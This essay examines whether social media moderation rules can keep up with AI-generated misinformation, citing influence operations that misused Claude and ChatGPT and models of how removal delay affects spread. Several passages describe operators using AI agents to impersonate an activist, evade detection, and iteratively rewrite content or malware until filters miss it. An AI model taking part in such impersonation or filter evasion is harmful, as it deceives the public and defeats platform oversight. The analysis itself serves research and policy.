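# Whether platform rules can keep pace with AI-enabled misinformation

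## How platform rules on misinformation work

Content moderation is the process of deciding which posts a platform leaves up, labels with a warning, shows to fewer people or removes. Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), TikTok, YouTube and their competitors moderate posts under written rules, which software and thousands of human reviewers apply. These rules cover misinformation along with other subjects, such as nudity, threats and fraud. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it intends to deceive; when they do, it is also called disinformation.

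Misinformation is hard to write rules against because nobody can list every false statement in advance. A company can describe the nudity it forbids, and users can obey that rule even if they think it is silly. Meta's published policy, *Misinformation*, acknowledges that "what is true one minute may not be true the next minute" and that the company could not enforce a plain ban. Meta therefore removes only a few specified kinds of falsehood and treats the rest less strictly.

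### The four layers

The decision on a single post depends on four layers: the law, the company's published rule, its internal guidance for reviewers, and the software and people that apply the rule.

Companies' own rules, rather than legislatures or courts, settle most disputes about false posts, because a false statement is often lawful unless it also amounts to fraud, defamation or some other offence. Miguel (2023), of the research group EU DisinfoLab, pointed out that even the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties for online platforms, mentions disinformation only in its recitals, the explanatory preamble. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, rather than to remove content reported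 as illegal.

The 99% figure covers decisions of every kind, including those on nudity and scams, and does not mean that 99% of the content was lawful. Platforms file their decisions in an EU database under one of two grounds, illegality or breach of terms. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical specification for those filings, allows but does not require a platform that cites its terms to add that the content was also illegal. The 99% figure probably comes from these filings, and if so, it includes some illegal content.

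Each company sets its own published rules and can change them without outside approval. According to Meta's *How we update the Community Standards*, a Content Policy team drafts the rules, an Integrity team assesses their likely effects and builds the detection software, and a Global Operations team enforces them and reports unclear wording. Facebook (2019) described a twice-monthly global meeting where staff debate proposed changes after consulting experts and studying data. At YouTube, an executive group reviews each proposal, and the chief executive is among those who approve it.

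Some of Meta's misinformation rules are very specific. Meta removes claims that vaccines cause autism or that the polio vaccine does not prevent polio, but allows the claim that the COVID-19 vaccine does not prevent infection. Other rules require case-by-case judgment. Meta removes a false claim when expert partners conclude that it is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm. The policy's change log lists eleven earlier versions between July 2023 and April 2025, though the dates alone do not show how much changed each time.

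Reviewers need more detail than the public rules give them. *Policy Development*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), explains that internal guidance often takes the form of decision trees, with instructions for common and unusual cases. Companies have usually kept this guidance confidential, partly because people could use it to evade the rules and partly because it changes too often to keep a public version current. Facebook published its guidelines in April 2018, as it announced in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*. Companies also keep lists, such as lists of banned groups or slurs. If a company relies on a government's list of terrorist groups and the government adds a name, the platform's treatment of that group changes even though the wording of the rule does not.

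This makes internal guidance quick to change, but changes can also get lost. In 2017 Facebook wrote an exception that allowed users to discuss the prison conditions of people it had designated as dangerous. The next year it moved to a new review system and failed to carry the exception over. It noticed in 2021, and only because a user had appealed to the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to rule on individual posts. In *Öcalan’s isolation*, the Board objected that the company had kept the exception hidden from the public, so users could not point out the mistake. Facebook could not work out how many posts it had wrongly removed in the meantime.

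Software and human reviewers apply the rules at the lowest level. TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to California's attorney general, describes software that checks each video before anyone can see it. The software automatically removes the clearest violations and passes doubtful cases to reviewers. For misinformation, TikTok uses AI models to extract a video's claims so that a moderator can assess them directly, and it keeps a store of claims that fact-checkers have already examined. Its specialist teams can add keywords and detection rules without changing the published guidelines.

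A change in the law or in a platform's published rules creates work at each later stage of moderation. If a country outlaws Holocaust denial, to use TSPA's example, a company must choose between blocking such posts in that country and banning them everywhere. A new published rule then needs guidance, which has to be tested. In the process YouTube described in December 2022, its most experienced moderators try the draft guidance first. If they apply it accurately, hundreds of others try it, and staff revise the text until the larger group is about as accurate, which "can take a few months". The results then help train the detection models, which are also tested before the rule takes effect. Hiring more reviewers would not quickly remove the delay, because they need training too. According to Meta's *How review teams are trained*, reviewers spend at least 80 hours with a live instructor before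 they practise on a copy of the review system.

### What a platform can do to a post

Meta groups its measures under "remove, reduce and inform". The EU database has a more detailed list of measures, and a platform can combine several of them in one decision.

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Removal or blocking | The post disappears, everywhere or in some countries |
| Label | The post stays up with a notice or added context |
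| Reduced recommendation (demotion) | The post stays up, but fewer people meet it in feeds and suggestions |
| Age or interaction limit | Minors cannot see the post, or users cannot interact with it freely |
| Loss of advertising income | The platform suspends or ends payments to the creator |
| Account penalty | The account holder loses features for a time, or loses the account |

Meta usually does not remove misinformation. It may label a realistic AI-generated video that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter, and it tries to limit the spread of many other falsehoods or add context to them. TikTok can keep a video out of the For You feed, its main stream of recommendations, and make it harder to find in search. YouTube has separate guidelines for advertising, so a video can be allowed on the site but earn its maker no advertising money.

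Account penalties increase with repeated violations. Meta issues a warning for most first violations on Facebook. A seventh strike brings a one-day ban on creating content, a tenth brings a 30-day ban, and persistent offenders lose their accounts. TikTok's strikes expire after 90 days.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an academic audit of the EU filings, notes that critics accuse platforms of censorship for milder measures, such as reducing the visibility of content, as well as for removing it.

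### Claim, variant and narrative

A claim is a single checkable statement. A variant is a reworded, translated or remade version of a claim, image or video. A narrative is a storyline that many claims can support, so refuting one claim does not end it. An invented flood scare in a town called Halvern has all three.

| Version | Time | What people post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:00 | An old video of a flood abroad, with the caption "The Halvern dam has broken and they are not telling us" |
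| 2 | 09:00 | The same video, cropped, with the caption in two other languages |
| 3 | 11:00 | An AI-generated clip of a newsreader announcing that the dam has broken |
| 4 | 15:00 | After the water authority shows live pictures of the intact dam: "They opened the gates in secret last night to flood the east side" |
| 5 | Next day | "Why will nobody at the water authority answer a simple question?" |

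Versions 1, 2 and 3 contain the same claim, that the dam has broken, and the live pictures disprove it. Version 4 contains a new claim, which the intact dam does not disprove. Version 5 contains no statement that can be checked. But all five support the same narrative, that the authorities are hiding the truth about the flood.

Software that looks for copies has a fair chance of catching version 2, because it shares footage with version 1. Version 3 shares none, so the system has to recognise the claim itself. Under Meta's policy, expert partners would have to judge afresh whether version 4 is true and what dangers it poses. Until someone can confirm what happened at the gates, it might count as an "unverifiable rumour", Meta's term for a claim that is nearly impossible to trace, lacks an authoritative source, or is too vague to debunk. Version 5 contains nothing for a fact-checker to rate,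 and a company that removed it would be removing a resident's question to a public body.

### One post, from report to appeal

Suppose a user on TikTok reports version 1. Technology handles clear-cut violations, but this post goes to moderators trained in misinformation, who can search the database of checked claims or ask a fact-checking partner. If they find a violation, TikTok removes the video, tells its author why and normally adds a strike to the account. The person who reported it can look up the outcome in the app. The author can appeal, and a moderator then decides whether to restore the video. According to the European Commission, in the EU the company must give the author a statement of reasons for any removal or restriction, and an author who loses the internal appeal can turn to an independent dispute body.

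The real post behind the Oversight Board's Öcalan case went through much the same process, although Facebook's software flagged it and the rule at issue concerned dangerous individuals. The user posted it on 25 January 2021, and a moderator removed it 18 days later, on 12 February. A second moderator upheld the removal, the user appealed to the Board, and Facebook restored the post on 23 April, after 70 days offline.

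Such mistakes also affect people who fight misinformation. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact describes in *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) how TikTok removed the organisation's video on how to avoid falsehoods about the conflict in the Middle East. TikTok cited its rule on violent and criminal behaviour and rejected the appeal.

The rate of such errors is hard to establish. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed internally since the DSA gave them that right. People presumably appeal when they think they have a case, so the error rate across all decisions should be lower. From July to September 2022, YouTube removed 5.6 million videos and reinstated about 29,000, which was roughly 11% of those appealed but only 0.5% of those removed. The 0.5% figure understates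 the error rate, since some people with a good case never appeal.

### Three speeds

Whether rules can keep pace depends on three speeds that are easy to run together:

- **The speed of the narrative** is how soon it moves to a claim that earlier decisions do not cover. In Halvern that took seven hours, from version 1 to version 4.
- **Enforcement delay** is the time from a post's publication to the platform's action on it.
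- **Revision lag** is the time from the first notable appearance of a kind of content to a rule in force that covers it.

A platform can have a short enforcement delay and a long revision lag. For example, a company might remove every copy of versions 1 to 3 within 40 minutes but have no rule that covers version 4. Posts of version 4 stay up, and because the company never acts on them, they don't count toward its average enforcement delay, so its published figures look excellent all week.

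TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, and 94.4% of the violating content came down within 24 hours of upload, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* (2026). That is quick, but the percentage covers only content, on any subject, that TikTok found and judged to break its rules. It excludes false videos that nobody noticed or that no rule covered. TikTok's American operator told California in April 2026 that the Community Guidelines had not changed since its previous report. This does not prove a harmful lag, because the old text may have been adequate, but it does mean that the 94.4% is evidence only about enforcement.

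Revision lag is harder to measure because someone has to decide when it begins. In September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, Miguel compared the rules of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that only Facebook's and TikTok's policies against disinformation named artificial intelligence directly. By June 2024, YouTube's did as well. That could be called a lag of a year or more, although X and TikTok already had wording on "synthetic media" that covered some of the same content. A general ban on deceptive editing may also cover a new technique that it does not name.

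Much new misinformation needs no new rule. A false polling date breaks Meta's policy on voting regardless of how it is worded or what software produced it. Revision lag matters when a narrative shifts to claims that the existing wording does not cover, as it did in Halvern at three in the afternoon. The company then has to notice the gap, decide whether to close it with a new list entry, new guidance or a new published rule, and get the change to its reviewers and models while people are still sharing the story.

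## Whether AI makes misleading narratives change faster

A fixed rule fails when a narrative moves to a claim that the rule does not cover. In Halvern that move needed no technology, since anyone could have typed the story about gates opening in secret. So it is not obvious that generative AI makes such moves faster, and people who say that AI speeds up misinformation can mean several things:

- People can make more false content for the same effort.
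- They can make more variants of each claim, for example by putting one rumour into twenty languages.
- They can make more realistic fakes, like the newsreader in version 3.
- They can test versions more quickly, by publishing several, seeing which one spreads and making more like it.

### More content

The evidence from 2024 favoured those who doubted that AI fakes would disrupt elections. More than 2 billion people in at least 50 countries voted that year, amid speculation that fakes would affect the results. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated content had changed the outcome of any major election, though they saw a growing risk to public trust in information, according to Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections*. In Britain, fact-checkers spent more time on statements such as Rishi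 Sunak's disputed claim that Labour would raise household taxes by £2,000 than on AI fakes, according to Tobitt (2024), in *Politicians’ claims rather than AI fakes have kept UK election fact-checkers busy*. These findings do not rule out an effect too small or diffuse to detect, because nobody can rerun an election without the fakes.

Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) described a sharp increase in the volume of AI misinformation. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reported that, by October 2026, AI-generated falsehoods made up nearly a quarter of everything the organisation checked. Fact-checkers choose what to check and may favour striking videos, so AI's share of all misinformation could differ. Most of Full Fact's checks still concerned something else. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reported Full Fact's finding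 that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication.

The evidence on how much work it takes to produce misleading stories is more direct, because AI companies can see what their customers ask for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used the company's Claude models. In one, a single person in Bangladesh ran a program that wrote fake news in batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. The program produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for livestreams aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, a party out of power. Anthropic traced another operation to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, which published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 invented news sites.

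Harm does not rise in proportion to the amount of content. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study by Full Fact with the University of Westminster, covers 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026 and together drew tens of millions of views. Researchers classed 94 items (83.9%) as substantively misleading and the other 18 as only narrowly inaccurate. But they judged that only 46 items (41.1%) had substantive potential for specific consequences, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health, and that the other 66 had little or none. These harm ratings reflect what an item could do, not how many people were harmed. Full Fact also calls the collection a snapshot, so the percentages may not hold for AI misinformation in general.

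### More variants

LKM Company's system worked in about 20 languages and rewrote the same source story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic found that LKM's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another on 11 September 2025, each in a tone suited to its region. Another operation ran a fake outlet called Malaysia Pulse, which used the model to rewrite real Malaysian reporting several times and published the result under invented bylines.

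Smaller changes can also get past a narrowly worded rule. Full Fact's *Culture & Society* page lists two viral AI videos with nearly the same false quotation about deaths from water shortages. In one, Bill Gates says a billion people will die by 2027, and in the other, Elon Musk says over a billion could die by 2030. A list of banned claims that named only Gates would not have covered the Musk video.

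People can make variants easily without AI, though. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) covers an AI-generated clip, in circulation since 2025, that people shared in October 2026 as evidence of Ukrainian military losses. Somebody generated the explosion once, and later users only had to change the caption. AI makes it easy to produce variants like version 3 in Halvern, which shared no footage with the original.

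A variant restates an existing claim, and in several of Anthropic's cases people had settled the claims before they used Claude. The person behind a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya decided on the messages first, then had Claude turn them into batches of 50 tweets. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic also supplied the topics and talking points. The Bangladeshi program did invent stories, which is closer to what a rule that lists known falsehoods would miss. But a companion script posted the videos to YouTube on a schedule set a month ahead, so they were not responses to the latest fact-checks.

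### More realistic content

AI images and video are now good enough to fool people with expert advisers. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran started a war on 28 February 2026, President Trump believed an AI-generated video of the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln on fire until a general told him the ship was undamaged. A former French ambassador to Israel shared fake videos of missiles destroying Tel Aviv. A fake video of the Burj Khalifa tower in Dubai in flames drew tens of millions of views, according to BBC Verify. Similar fakes had circulated during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, including a video of supposed damage in Haifa.

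Such cases cannot show how often people are fooled, and the available figures give only a partial answer. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact, reported by Gulf Today, just 3% of people found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine or AI-generated. That measures confidence rather than accuracy. On text, The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) cites a study in which AI-written election disinformation was indistinguishable from authentic journalism in more than half of the instances evaluated. A skilled human writer could presumably do the same, so the main change for text is probably that disinformation costs less to produce.

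Much of the false content in the 2026 war needed no AI. People passed off video-game footage as combat, and old explosions in Ukraine and China as strikes on Israel. They shared photographs of a 2025 blast in Port Sudan as an Iranian attack on the American base in Djibouti. Michael Flynn, a former US national security adviser, spread a false report that a member of Iran's interim leadership had died in a strike. In Europe, people treated the movements of an Israeli government aircraft as proof that Prime Minister Netanyahu had fled to Berlin, although there was no evidence he was on board. These examples are not enough to estimate AI's share of the false content.

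Not all the AI fakes came from the Iranian state, either. *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, by the security company Recorded Future, describes Tehran's production of AI propaganda as rapid. But many accounts that spread misinformation had no established link to the government, as PolitiFact pointed out, and some creators wanted money from viral posts. X's head of product said that a man in Pakistan had hacked 31 accounts, renamed them "Iran War Monitor" or something similar, and used them to post AI war videos.

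Realistic fakes also make genuine pictures harder to verify. After a missile killed at least 165 people at a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab, a real photograph of the mass burial circulated. Google's chatbot Gemini attributed it to an earthquake in Turkey, and X's chatbot Grok attributed it to COVID-19 burials in Jakarta. Platforms therefore have to spend time checking real images as well as fake ones, during the hours when most people want to see them.

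### Quicker testing

There is much less evidence that people use AI to find out which version of a story spreads. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, testing narratives about American data centres. CyberScoop reported little evidence that the campaigns got much attention outside their own networks, so the operators cannot have learned much about what real Americans would share.

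Anthropic found something closer to a measuring system in the Malaysian operation, which it linked to a technology company in Istanbul. The operation's platform managed over 1,000 fake X accounts, and its dashboards tracked the likes and views they generated for each target. But the operator could also set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. The dashboards' view counts could therefore include artificial views, which makes them a poor guide to what people like.

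Rapid testing would be easier with accounts that AI runs under little supervision, and operators have already used some of the parts:

- Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 personas, which engaged with thousands of real accounts.
- In an operation that Anthropic linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, a shared AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and held live conversations with his contacts. Its operators kept files of banned words and ways to avoid detection, and updated them over time.

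Other evidence concerns what such systems might do. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that has apparently turned to generative AI for its influence work in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A Lawfare podcast discussed the documents' "Smart Propaganda System", which collects millions of data points daily, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. Internal documents are better evidence of a company's plans than of its results. AI CERTs, a training company, summarised a University of Southern California simulation in which dozens of AI agents coordinated their messages after a single instruction to support a candidate. The experiment suggests that agents can organise themselves without a script, but it did not test their messages on people.

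The best reason to take the forecasts seriously comes from hacking. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Someone could use AI agents the same way to publish posts, see which ones the platform removes, then rewrite and republish them. Evading a rule would probably be easier to automate than finding a popular story, because a removal is a clear signal, while popularity depends on people and takes time to show.

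### Supply and demand

Many sceptics think the focus on production is a mistake. They argue that misinformation was never scarce, so making more of it changes little. In their view, it is limited by how much of it people want and whether anyone with an audience will distribute it.

The campaigns that AI companies have caught give this argument a good deal of support. The companies rate them on the six-level Breakout Scale. As Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains, level 1 means a campaign stayed within a single community or platform, and level 6 means it triggered a policy response or some other concrete action, such as violence. None of the five campaigns in that early OpenAI report scored above 2.

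OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two more ambitious campaigns. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America. Its local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for, and produced much of its published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of these falsehoods spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly for reports to a superior. OpenAI rated the operation level 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

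The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Most of the outlets were small or midsize, though one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew relatively few likes, views or replies. More generally, NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that efforts to place stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than fake accounts did. OpenAI thought the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

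Across the cases from both companies, reach follows the means of distribution more closely than the amount of content.

| Operation | AI output | Distribution | Breakout level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Tweets in batches of 50 | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | 1 |
| LKM Company | At least 8,913 articles | About 70 invented news sites and over 300 X accounts | 2 |
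| Bangladeshi fake news | At least 300 false stories | Videos on several social media platforms | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts and forged documents | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | 4 |
| Russian operation in Latin America | Fake leaks and audio scripts | Online posts and news outlets | 5 |

Anthropic and OpenAI both connected the last two operations in the table to Politology, an organisation with roots in the influence work of Russia's Wagner Group. The radio station in the Central African Republic dates from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Its operators already had an audience when they started using AI.

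A convincing front does not guarantee a large audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with supposed affiliates and research papers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* judged its infrastructure substantial but its reach modest. Audience demand also seems to matter. CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* compared three themes in Iranian messages on the social network Bluesky and found that rhetoric about existing divisions over the war was associated with larger reach. This is only a correlation, but it fits the view that propaganda works best when it tells people what they already partly believe.

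One reply is that these cases understate what AI can do, because the companies shut down some operations before they could build an audience and never see operators who run downloadable models on their own machines. Another is that average reach matters little when attempts cost almost nothing, since an operator can accept hundreds of failures for one success. On one TikTok channel with an AI newsreader, according to OpenAI, the least viewed video had 87 views and the most viewed had 63,300. However, OpenAI found no sign that even these videos resonated more widely.

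A third reply is that engagement is the wrong measure. The commentator endhitz, in *The robots are trying to destroy democracy, but first, a typo*, argues that even unbelievable images reinforce existing political biases over time, and that propaganda people ignore can still enter chatbots' answers through their training data. This argument is plausible but hard to test, and it can make any failed campaign look like a success. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, more cautiously argues that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether they change public opinion remains in question.

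The sceptics' argument is convincing for covert campaigns in ordinary times. It is much weaker in a war or a disaster, when millions of people are looking for pictures of an event that few cameras have recorded. A fake such as the Burj Khalifa video can then reach them before genuine footage does, without needing a radio station to spread it.

### Which effect would defeat a fixed rule

There is good evidence that AI has increased the amount of false content, and operators have clearly used it to produce many variants of the same claim. There is also good evidence that AI has made fake images and video more realistic, though it consists mostly of examples. A well-written rule can still cover all of this content, because it applies to a false claim no matter how many copies people post or how convincing they look. But the greater volume, variety and realism all give reviewers and software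 more work, so enforcement takes longer. Badly written rules are more vulnerable. A list of exact phrases fails against variants, and a rule that depends on visible signs of AI fails against realistic fakes.

Quick testing could defeat even a carefully worded rule, but this effect has the least evidence behind it. An operator who could try fifty claims in an afternoon and see which ones spread and which stayed up would find the story about the gates without reading the rule. The operator could then use the gap until the company closed it, which might take months. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have described parts of such a system, but not a complete working one. But a Halvern resident with a grudge against the water authority could find the same gap by luck, and the company would be just as slow to close it.

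## How much a delay costs

A company that acts late can still prevent some harm if people are still sharing the post. How much it prevents depends on how quickly the post reaches its audience. The usual measure of this speed is the half-life, the time a post takes to get half of the direct reactions it will ever get.

### How long posts last

The half-life of a social media post ranges from minutes to months, depending on the platform. The most widely quoted figures come from *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts* (Graffius, 2026), a yearly set of averages for marketers.

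| Platform | Half-life, 2023 edition | Half-life, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| X (formerly Twitter) | 24 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 86 minutes |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 18 hours |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 10.6 days |
| Pinterest | 3.75 months | 4 months |

These figures are hard to check because Graffius pools data from many sources and explains little of the method. The TikTok figure of zero minutes, "with exceptions", is of little use for planning a review team.

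Academic measurements give somewhat longer times. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, repeatedly recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets and found a median half-life of 79.5 minutes. On Facebook, news and entertainment posts took a median of three hours to collect half of their likes, shares and comments, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). Views and reactions are different measures, so the figures need not match, but they all imply that a typical post on X or Facebook gets most of its views or reactions before a reviewer who needs a day decides what to do about it.

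Viral posts draw engagement for a little longer than ordinary ones. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group, found that about 78% of ordinary Facebook posts reach 80% of their lifetime engagement within one day, while viral posts take two days. The extra day helps platforms slightly, since a few posts account for most of what people see. In the Northeastern data, the top 1% of English-language posts drew 58% of all engagement.

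### From delay to harm

The half-life describes only a post's direct reactions. When someone reposts a false story, that repost attracts further reposts, and early removal prevents all of them. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, built a model that also counts these later reposts.

The model starts with n∗, the average number of further harmful posts that one harmful post generates directly. It works like the reproduction number of a disease. If n∗ is 0.75, a post produces 0.75 further posts on average, those produce 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56 more, and so on. The average total, including the first post, is 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 posts. As long as n∗ is below 1, the spread eventually dies out.

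Removing a post at time D stops it from generating any more. By then it has already generated n∗(D) further posts:

n∗(D) = n∗ × [1 − (c / (c + D))^θ]

The shift parameter c represents the wait before people start to react, which Schneider and Rizoiu set at half a minute. The exponent θ controls how quickly people lose interest and follows from the half-life, which equals c × (2^(1/θ) − 1).

The last step assumes that the platform also finds every harmful descendant and removes each one at time D after its own publication. The family then shrinks from 1 / (1 − n∗) posts to 1 / (1 − n∗(D)), and the share of harm avoided is:

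harm avoided = (n∗ − n∗(D)) / (1 − n∗(D))

Schneider and Rizoiu estimated these quantities from tweets posted in the second half of 2022. For the hashtag #climatescam, popular with people who deny climate change, the median n∗ was 0.75 and the median half-life was 7.48 minutes. With c at 0.5 minutes, that half-life gives a θ of about 0.25.

For removal after 24 hours (1,440 minutes), the fraction c / (c + D) is 0.5 / 1,440.5, or 0.000347, and raising it to the power 0.25 gives 0.136. So about 14% of the direct reactions are still to come, and n∗(D) is 0.75 × 0.864 = 0.648. The harm avoided is (0.750 − 0.648) / (1 − 0.648) = 0.102 / 0.352, or 29%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

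| Removal after | Direct reactions still to come | n∗(D) | Size of the family | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30% | 0.524 | 2.1 posts | 47% |
| 24 hours | 14% | 0.648 | 2.8 posts | 29% |
| 30 days | 6% | 0.706 | 3.4 posts | 15% |
| Never | none | 0.750 | 4 posts | 0% |

Even instant removal would avoid only 75%, because the first post counts as part of the family. The first hour of delay reduces that figure by about 28 percentage points, the next 23 hours by 18, and the following 29 days by 14. An operator who can shorten the delay for only some posts should prioritize those that are minutes old.

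Schneider and Rizoiu also studied #americafirst, a hashtag for nationalist politics in the United States. Late removal avoided only 13% of the harm there, less than half the figure for #climatescam. This is surprising because #americafirst posts had a longer half-life, 13.97 minutes, and about 19% of their direct reactions were still to come after 24 hours.

This is because #americafirst was less viral, with an n∗ of 0.44. Removal after a day reduces every generation of posts by the same proportion, and the reductions compound. For #climatescam, the first generation shrinks to 86% of its original size, the second to 75% and the third to 64%. Late removal therefore prevents more of the spread of a highly viral post, which has many later generations. It has less effect on a less viral post because few generations follow the first, and most of the first already exists by the next day. If #climatescam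 had kept its half-life but had an n∗ of 0.44, removal after 24 hours would have avoided only about 10%. Rizoiu and Schneider explain in a plain-language account that late moderation works by breaking the word-of-mouth cycle.

This greatly affects how long a platform can wait. To avoid 20% of the harm, it would have to remove #americafirst posts within 2.2 hours, while the formula gives about a week for #climatescam. Schneider and Rizoiu suggest that the people who flag posts concentrate on content with an n∗ above 0.8.

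The percentages can be misleading, though. A #climatescam post removed after a day still leaves a family of 2.8 posts, more than the 1.8 that an #americafirst post produces if it is left up. Late removal has a larger effect on viral content mainly because that content would otherwise spread much further.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption about descendants. If the platform removed the first post after 24 hours but none of its descendants, the harm avoided would fall from 29% to 10%. That is the more likely outcome when the descendants are remade variants, like the AI newsreader in Halvern, which software cannot match to the original footage.

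The 30-day figure also depends on some reactions arriving very late. The formula implies that a #climatescam post gains about 4% more direct reactions between the end of its first day and the end of its third. That is plausible, because Pfeffer and colleagues found that about two-thirds of tweets gained no more than 10% in views over the same period. But the formula also implies that 6% of all reactions arrive after a month, which is far beyond anything they measured, so the 15% is better read as an upper guess.

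### How long illegal posts stay up

Schneider and Rizoiu chose 24 hours because they understood that to be the Digital Services Act's limit. *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act sets no explicit deadline. It also measures how long platforms take to remove content, using the posting and removal dates that companies filed in the EU database during 2024.

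Truong and colleagues fitted a curve to each platform's removals, assuming, for simplicity, that an illegal post has the same chance of removal each day it stays up. The average delay is longer than the median because a minority of posts stay up for a very long time.

| Platform | Average delay | Median delay | Median if the curve follows the slowest removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 6 days | 4 days | 1,221 days |
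| Facebook | 31 days | 21 days | 390 days |
| Instagram | 87 days | 60 days | 340 days |
| Snapchat | 136 days | 94 days | 360 days |
| YouTube | 286 days | 198 days | 786 days |

The last column is a reason not to rank the platforms. The simple curve fits short delays reasonably well but long ones badly. When the researchers fitted it to the long delays instead, TikTok went from the fastest platform to the slowest. Delays also varied by type of content, with averages ranging from 1 to 54 days on TikTok and from 12 to 2,362 days on YouTube.

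The audit by Truong and colleagues counted only decisions that a platform had expressly filed as illegal content, such as scams, copyright violations and child sexual abuse material. It does not cover misinformation, most of which is lawful. Facebook filed 8,613 such decisions in 2024, out of 487.5 million. The 31-day figure for Facebook therefore doesn't show how long a false rumour stays up. It also doesn't contradict TikTok's much faster overall removal figure, which covers violations of every kind. The companies report these data themselves, and *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) found that early concerns about the database persisted a year after its launch.

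The audit measures delay from when a user publishes the post, while the companies' own transparency reports measure it from when someone notifies them. Most platforms reported a median delay below 24 hours in 2024. If both sets of figures are roughly right, most of the delay comes before anyone has told the company about the post, and a legal deadline that runs from the notification cannot shorten that part. Truong and colleagues add that a tight deadline leaves less time to judge whether a post is unlawful, which makes wrongful removals more likely.

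### Two answers for a one-day delay

Truong and colleagues then simulated how such delays affect the spread of illegal posts. Their model has about 10,000 accounts, connected in a network taken from Twitter data. At each step, an account writes a new message or reposts one from its feed, and it is more likely to repost messages that are appealing, popular and recent. The researchers ran the model without removals, then with removals at various speeds, and compared the results.

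When the average delay was under nine hours, removing illegal content prevented 95% to 100% of its spread. With an average delay of one day, removal cut reach (the number of accounts that saw any illegal content) by about 60%. Beyond 46 days, it had almost no effect. By this measure, TikTok and Facebook remove illegal content soon enough to have some effect, but Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube do not.

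The 60% is more than twice Schneider and Rizoiu's 29% for the same delay, and over four times their 13%. Part of the gap arises because Schneider and Rizoiu counted harmful posts, while Truong and colleagues counted the accounts that saw them. The models also differ in how removal works and how fast people share.

In the simulation, the platform takes one day on average to remove a post. It removes some within minutes and others after several days, and the quick removals prevent a disproportionate amount of harm. Schneider and Rizoiu assume the platform removes every post at exactly 24 hours. Averaging their formula over the same kind of random delays makes little difference, raising the harm avoided for #climatescam from 29% to about 33%.

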